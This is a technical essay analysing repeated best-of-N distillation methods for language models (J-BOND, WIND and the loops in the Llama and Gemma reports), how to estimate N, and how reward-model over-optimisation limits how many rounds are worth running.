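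The curve also contains little information about the top of the ranking. Outputs at the 99.9th and 99.9999th percentiles have log quantiles of about −0.001 and −0.000001, so moving probability from one to the other barely changes the average.

### J-BOND on the Gemma models

J-BOND draws only two anchor samples per prompt, which are too few to estimate a quantile well, so it gives the model's own sample a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchors and 0 otherwise. An output at anchor quantile u scores below both with probability (1 − u)², so its expected reward is −ln 16 · (1 − u)². This equals the ideal reward, ln u, at the median, where both are −ln 2, but differs from it at most other quantiles.

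If a developer took this shortcut, training on the backward part alone, and reached its exact optimum, the density ratio to the anchor would be about 1.91 · 16^(−(1−u)²), whereas best-of-2 gives 2u.

| One round | Exact best-of-2 | Optimum of J-BOND's backward loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average quantile | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| KL divergence | 0.193 | 0.209 |
| Ratio at the top | 2 | 1.91 |
| Ratio at the bottom | 0 | 0.12 |

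The averages are close, but small differences for the top-ranked outputs compound over repeated rounds. Ten such rounds would make the top-ranked output about 660 times, rather than 1,024 times, as likely as under the base model. Even perfect training on this loss would only approximate the identity.

Sessa and colleagues ran J-BOND on Google's 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models, using conversational prompts. On the 7B model, the KL divergence from the base model rose linearly. Exact repeated best-of-2 would also give nearly linear growth after the first few rounds, with a slope of ln 2 per round, or 0.014 per step if the anchor changes every 50 steps. However, any loop that multiplies N by a constant factor gives linear growth, so testing the prediction requires comparing the slopes.

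"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" compares J-BOND with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, at four strengths of KL penalty from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE at all four strengths. On the 2B model, a faster-moving anchor raised the reward faster, and a stronger penalty for diverging from the anchor slowed the movement and improved the trade-off.

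The comparison of anchors on the 7B model is evidence that distillation was not exact. A slowly moving anchor gave a lower KL divergence at the same reward than one replaced every 50 steps. For exact best-of-N from one base model, N determines both the average reward and the KL divergence, so two models with equal rewards but different divergences can't both be best-of-N models with the same N on every prompt.

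### Three readings that should agree

A researcher could test the identity directly by estimating N in three ways. The following relations hold for an exact best-of-N model with very many improbable outputs.

| Measurement | Formula | Value for N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the base model | N/(N + 1) | 0.941 |
| Average log of the base quantile | −1/N | −0.0625 |
| KL divergence from the base model | ln N − 1 + 1/N | 1.835 |

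After four rounds of best-of-2 or two rounds of best-of-4, all three measurements should give N = 16. If they agree on a smaller number, the model may still be a best-of-N of the base model, but N has grown more slowly than n^k. If they disagree, the model has some other distribution. The next table shows the N that each measurement would imply for four models.

| Model | From win rate | From log quantile | From KL |
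|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best-of-16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Best-of-16, with 5% of outputs from the base model | 11.4 | 9.1 | 12.6 |
| Quantilizer with the same KL as best-of-16 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 16 |
| Best-of-4 on half the prompts, best-of-64 on the rest | 8.3 | 7.5 | 17.2 |

The log quantile falls most in the second row because it is the reading most sensitive to poor outputs. In the last row, the model is an exact best-of-N on every prompt, and the readings differ only because they average over different values of N. The researcher should therefore compare the readings prompt by prompt. The prompts should have long, varied answers, because the continuous formulas are accurate for those.

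The win rate saturates early, which makes large values of N hard to estimate from it. At N = 16, a sample of 1,000 comparisons gives a 95 per cent range for N of about 13 to 22. At N = 1,024, the model would lose only about one of these comparisons, so the sample could hardly distinguish 1,024 from 2,048. Estimating the log quantile has a similar problem, because at N = 1,024 only about one base-model draw in 1,000 would outrank a typical output.

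The KL divergence can still be used to estimate N when N is large. Under exact best-of-N, the log ratio of a sample's current probability to its base probability has a standard deviation of (N − 1)/N, so an estimate of N from 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 3 per cent, whether N is 16 or 1,024.

Even if the three agreed, that would not prove that the cost bound holds, because they are all averages and can miss a rare output that training has made far too common. The researcher would also need to check the samples for individual log ratios above ln 16.

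### WIND's experiments

Before training language models, Yang and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated problem with 20 prompts, 100 possible outputs per prompt, a uniform base distribution and rewards drawn from a normal distribution. Repeated best-of-n and WIND both converged to the predicted limit when the base model was not mixed in, and WIND was slightly faster.

The simulation with mixing ran both methods for 5,000 iterations and varied β, the strength of the pull towards the base model, from 0.01 to 0.1. The final distributions were very close for small β. The paper's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because its bound is too loose. For 100 equally likely outputs and β = 0.01, it bounds the total absolute difference between the two distributions at about 308, but that difference can never exceed 2. The result therefore suggests that the two methods agree even where the bound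 is far too loose to be informative. The simulation used exact distributions, so it didn't test the effect of imperfect training.

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for three rounds, each using answers to 20,000 prompts. A separate preference model, PairRM, compared answers in pairs. Yang and colleagues compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, another method that trains a model against its own outputs. The table gives scores after the first and third rounds.

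| Benchmark | J-BOND variant | SPPO | WIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.12 → 76.12 | 75.44 → 74.91 | 75.82 → 77.18 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.70 → 77.36 | 79.80 → 80.86 | 78.73 → 79.31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.73 → 65.83 | 65.65 → 65.60 | 65.77 → 65.87 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, GPT-4 as judge) | 7.86 → 7.78 | 8.03 → 7.91 | 7.99 → 8.20 |

Yang and colleagues say that WIND improved consistently on the first three benchmarks while SPPO and the J-BOND variant got worse over the rounds. The table supports the claim about WIND better than the claim about the other two methods. SPPO's HellaSwag score rose in every round, and the J-BOND variant's score ended unchanged on GSM8K and slightly higher on MMLU. Most of the differences are small, and the table has no error bars.

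WIND also took less time to run, partly because it draws two answers per prompt while SPPO draws more to estimate win rates. But benchmark scores can't be converted into an equivalent n, and PairRM's pairwise comparisons may not form the single ranking that the n^k identity requires.

### Repeated rounds in production

Developers of large models have repeated selection and training for years, usually with changes between rounds. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of open models, describes five successive chat versions. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection sampling. Each time, it drew K answers per prompt from the latest model, kept the one that the newest reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. After that, it added a stage of reinforcement learning.

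The third version trained only on samples from the second and lost some abilities, such as writing rhyming poems. The developers then added top samples from all earlier rounds, which they say fixed the problem. They also checked progress with a second reward model trained on broader data. They saw no divergence between its scores and people's preferences, and suggested that repeated updates might be helping to prevent divergence.

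*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar loop, typically with 10 to 30 candidates per prompt. These usually came from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes from the best model for a particular skill. In later rounds, the developers added system prompts to control tone and format, and they adjusted the mix of training data each time.

More recent reports combine the loop with other methods. In its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind reports using improved versions of BOND alongside two techniques for averaging model weights. The rewards came from models of human preferences, code execution and checks of mathematical answers. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of the loop for a model that handles images and text. After each stage of reinforcement learning, the developers collected the model's correct answers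 to new, difficult prompts and used them to train a better starting model for the next stage. They report consistent improvements, but these cannot be attributed to selection alone because the model also went through reinforcement learning between rounds.

With exact distillation, four rounds with 10 candidates each limit the density ratio to at most 10,000. If the developers retrain the reward model between rounds, the ratio may be lower, so N can't be assumed to be 10,000.

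The *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* textbook describes fine-tuning the checkpoint that produced the samples, whereas Llama 2 restarted from the base model for each version. The difference wouldn't matter if training were exact, because the model would reach the same target from any starting point. Suppose training moves log-probabilities only halfway from the starting checkpoint to the best-of-10 target. After three rounds, N would be about 166 if each round continued from the previous model and about 141 if each restarted from the base model, compared with 1,000 in both cases under exact distillation.

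Reusing old samples also raises or lowers the result, depending on how the developer combines them. For two exact rounds with n = 10, the usual formula gives 100 for both N and the largest density ratio. If the second model trains on equal numbers of winners from each round, its largest density ratio is (10 + 100)/2 = 55, and no single N describes its distribution. If the developer instead pools the old and new candidates for each prompt and picks one winner, the winner's cumulative distribution is F^10 · F^100, so N is 110.

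Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, creates another discrepancy. For the Llama 2 chat model, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 candidates was between 1.2 and 1.3. The candidates came from a flatter distribution than the model's own, so the density ratios also need to include the effect of temperature.

### When the true reward peaks

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its verdicts. For a single best-of-n selection, the gold reward followed

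gain = d·(α − β·d), where d = √KL.

α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it (this β is unrelated to the one in WIND). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, which is equivalent to about 16 rounds of best-of-2.

If the proxy's ranking is fixed and distillation is exact, repeated rounds follow the same curve. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is (α/(2β))². Setting this equal to k·ln n − 1 + n^(−k) and solving for k gives the round where the gain peaks. Because α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data, the next table uses three illustrative ratios.

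| α/β | KL at the peak | N at the peak | Rounds of best-of-2 to the peak | Rounds to three-quarters of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 147 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 9 | 22,000 | 14.4 | 4.6 |

The last column suggests stopping well before the peak. With a ratio of 6, fewer than five rounds give three-quarters of the gain. Getting the remaining quarter takes almost ten more rounds and raises the cost bound from about 25 times the base cost to about 22,000 times.

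Retraining the reward model could postpone the peak. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances d add over rounds. Under the same assumptions, the best-of-n formula for k equal steps becomes d·(α − β·d/k), which moves the peak to k times its original distance. But the distances don't add for large rounds of best-of-n. Ten rounds of best-of-2 on one ranking have distances of 0.44 each, which sum to 4.4, while the total distance is only 2.4. Gao and colleagues call for experiments to test their assumptions over several rounds.

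Their results are also a reason for caution about J-BOND's better trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. J-BOND uses a different method, but it could have the same problem, and its reward–KL curves can't be used to check because they include no independent measure of quality.

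The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the approach in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-N up to 8,192, which corresponds to 13 exact rounds of best-of-2.

The highest gold reward grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but a formula using ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test could not tell which fit better. For the larger proxies, the square root was more clearly the better fit. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

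Aouad and colleagues' theory relates the number of rounds worth running to the amount of preference data. Their upper bound on the gain stops growing once the KL divergence reaches about ln(2pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. Doubling M raises this limit by ln 2, which is one more round of best-of-2. The selection rule they construct to show what is achievable gains only half as much from each doubling. By these estimates, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would justify between four and nine extra rounds.

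That estimate applies to the average true reward, and the theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and independent between responses. A catastrophe that happens once in a million outputs doesn't fit this assumption. The experiments averaged gold rewards over 128 prompts, so they could show steady improvement while the probability of a catastrophic output doubled every round.
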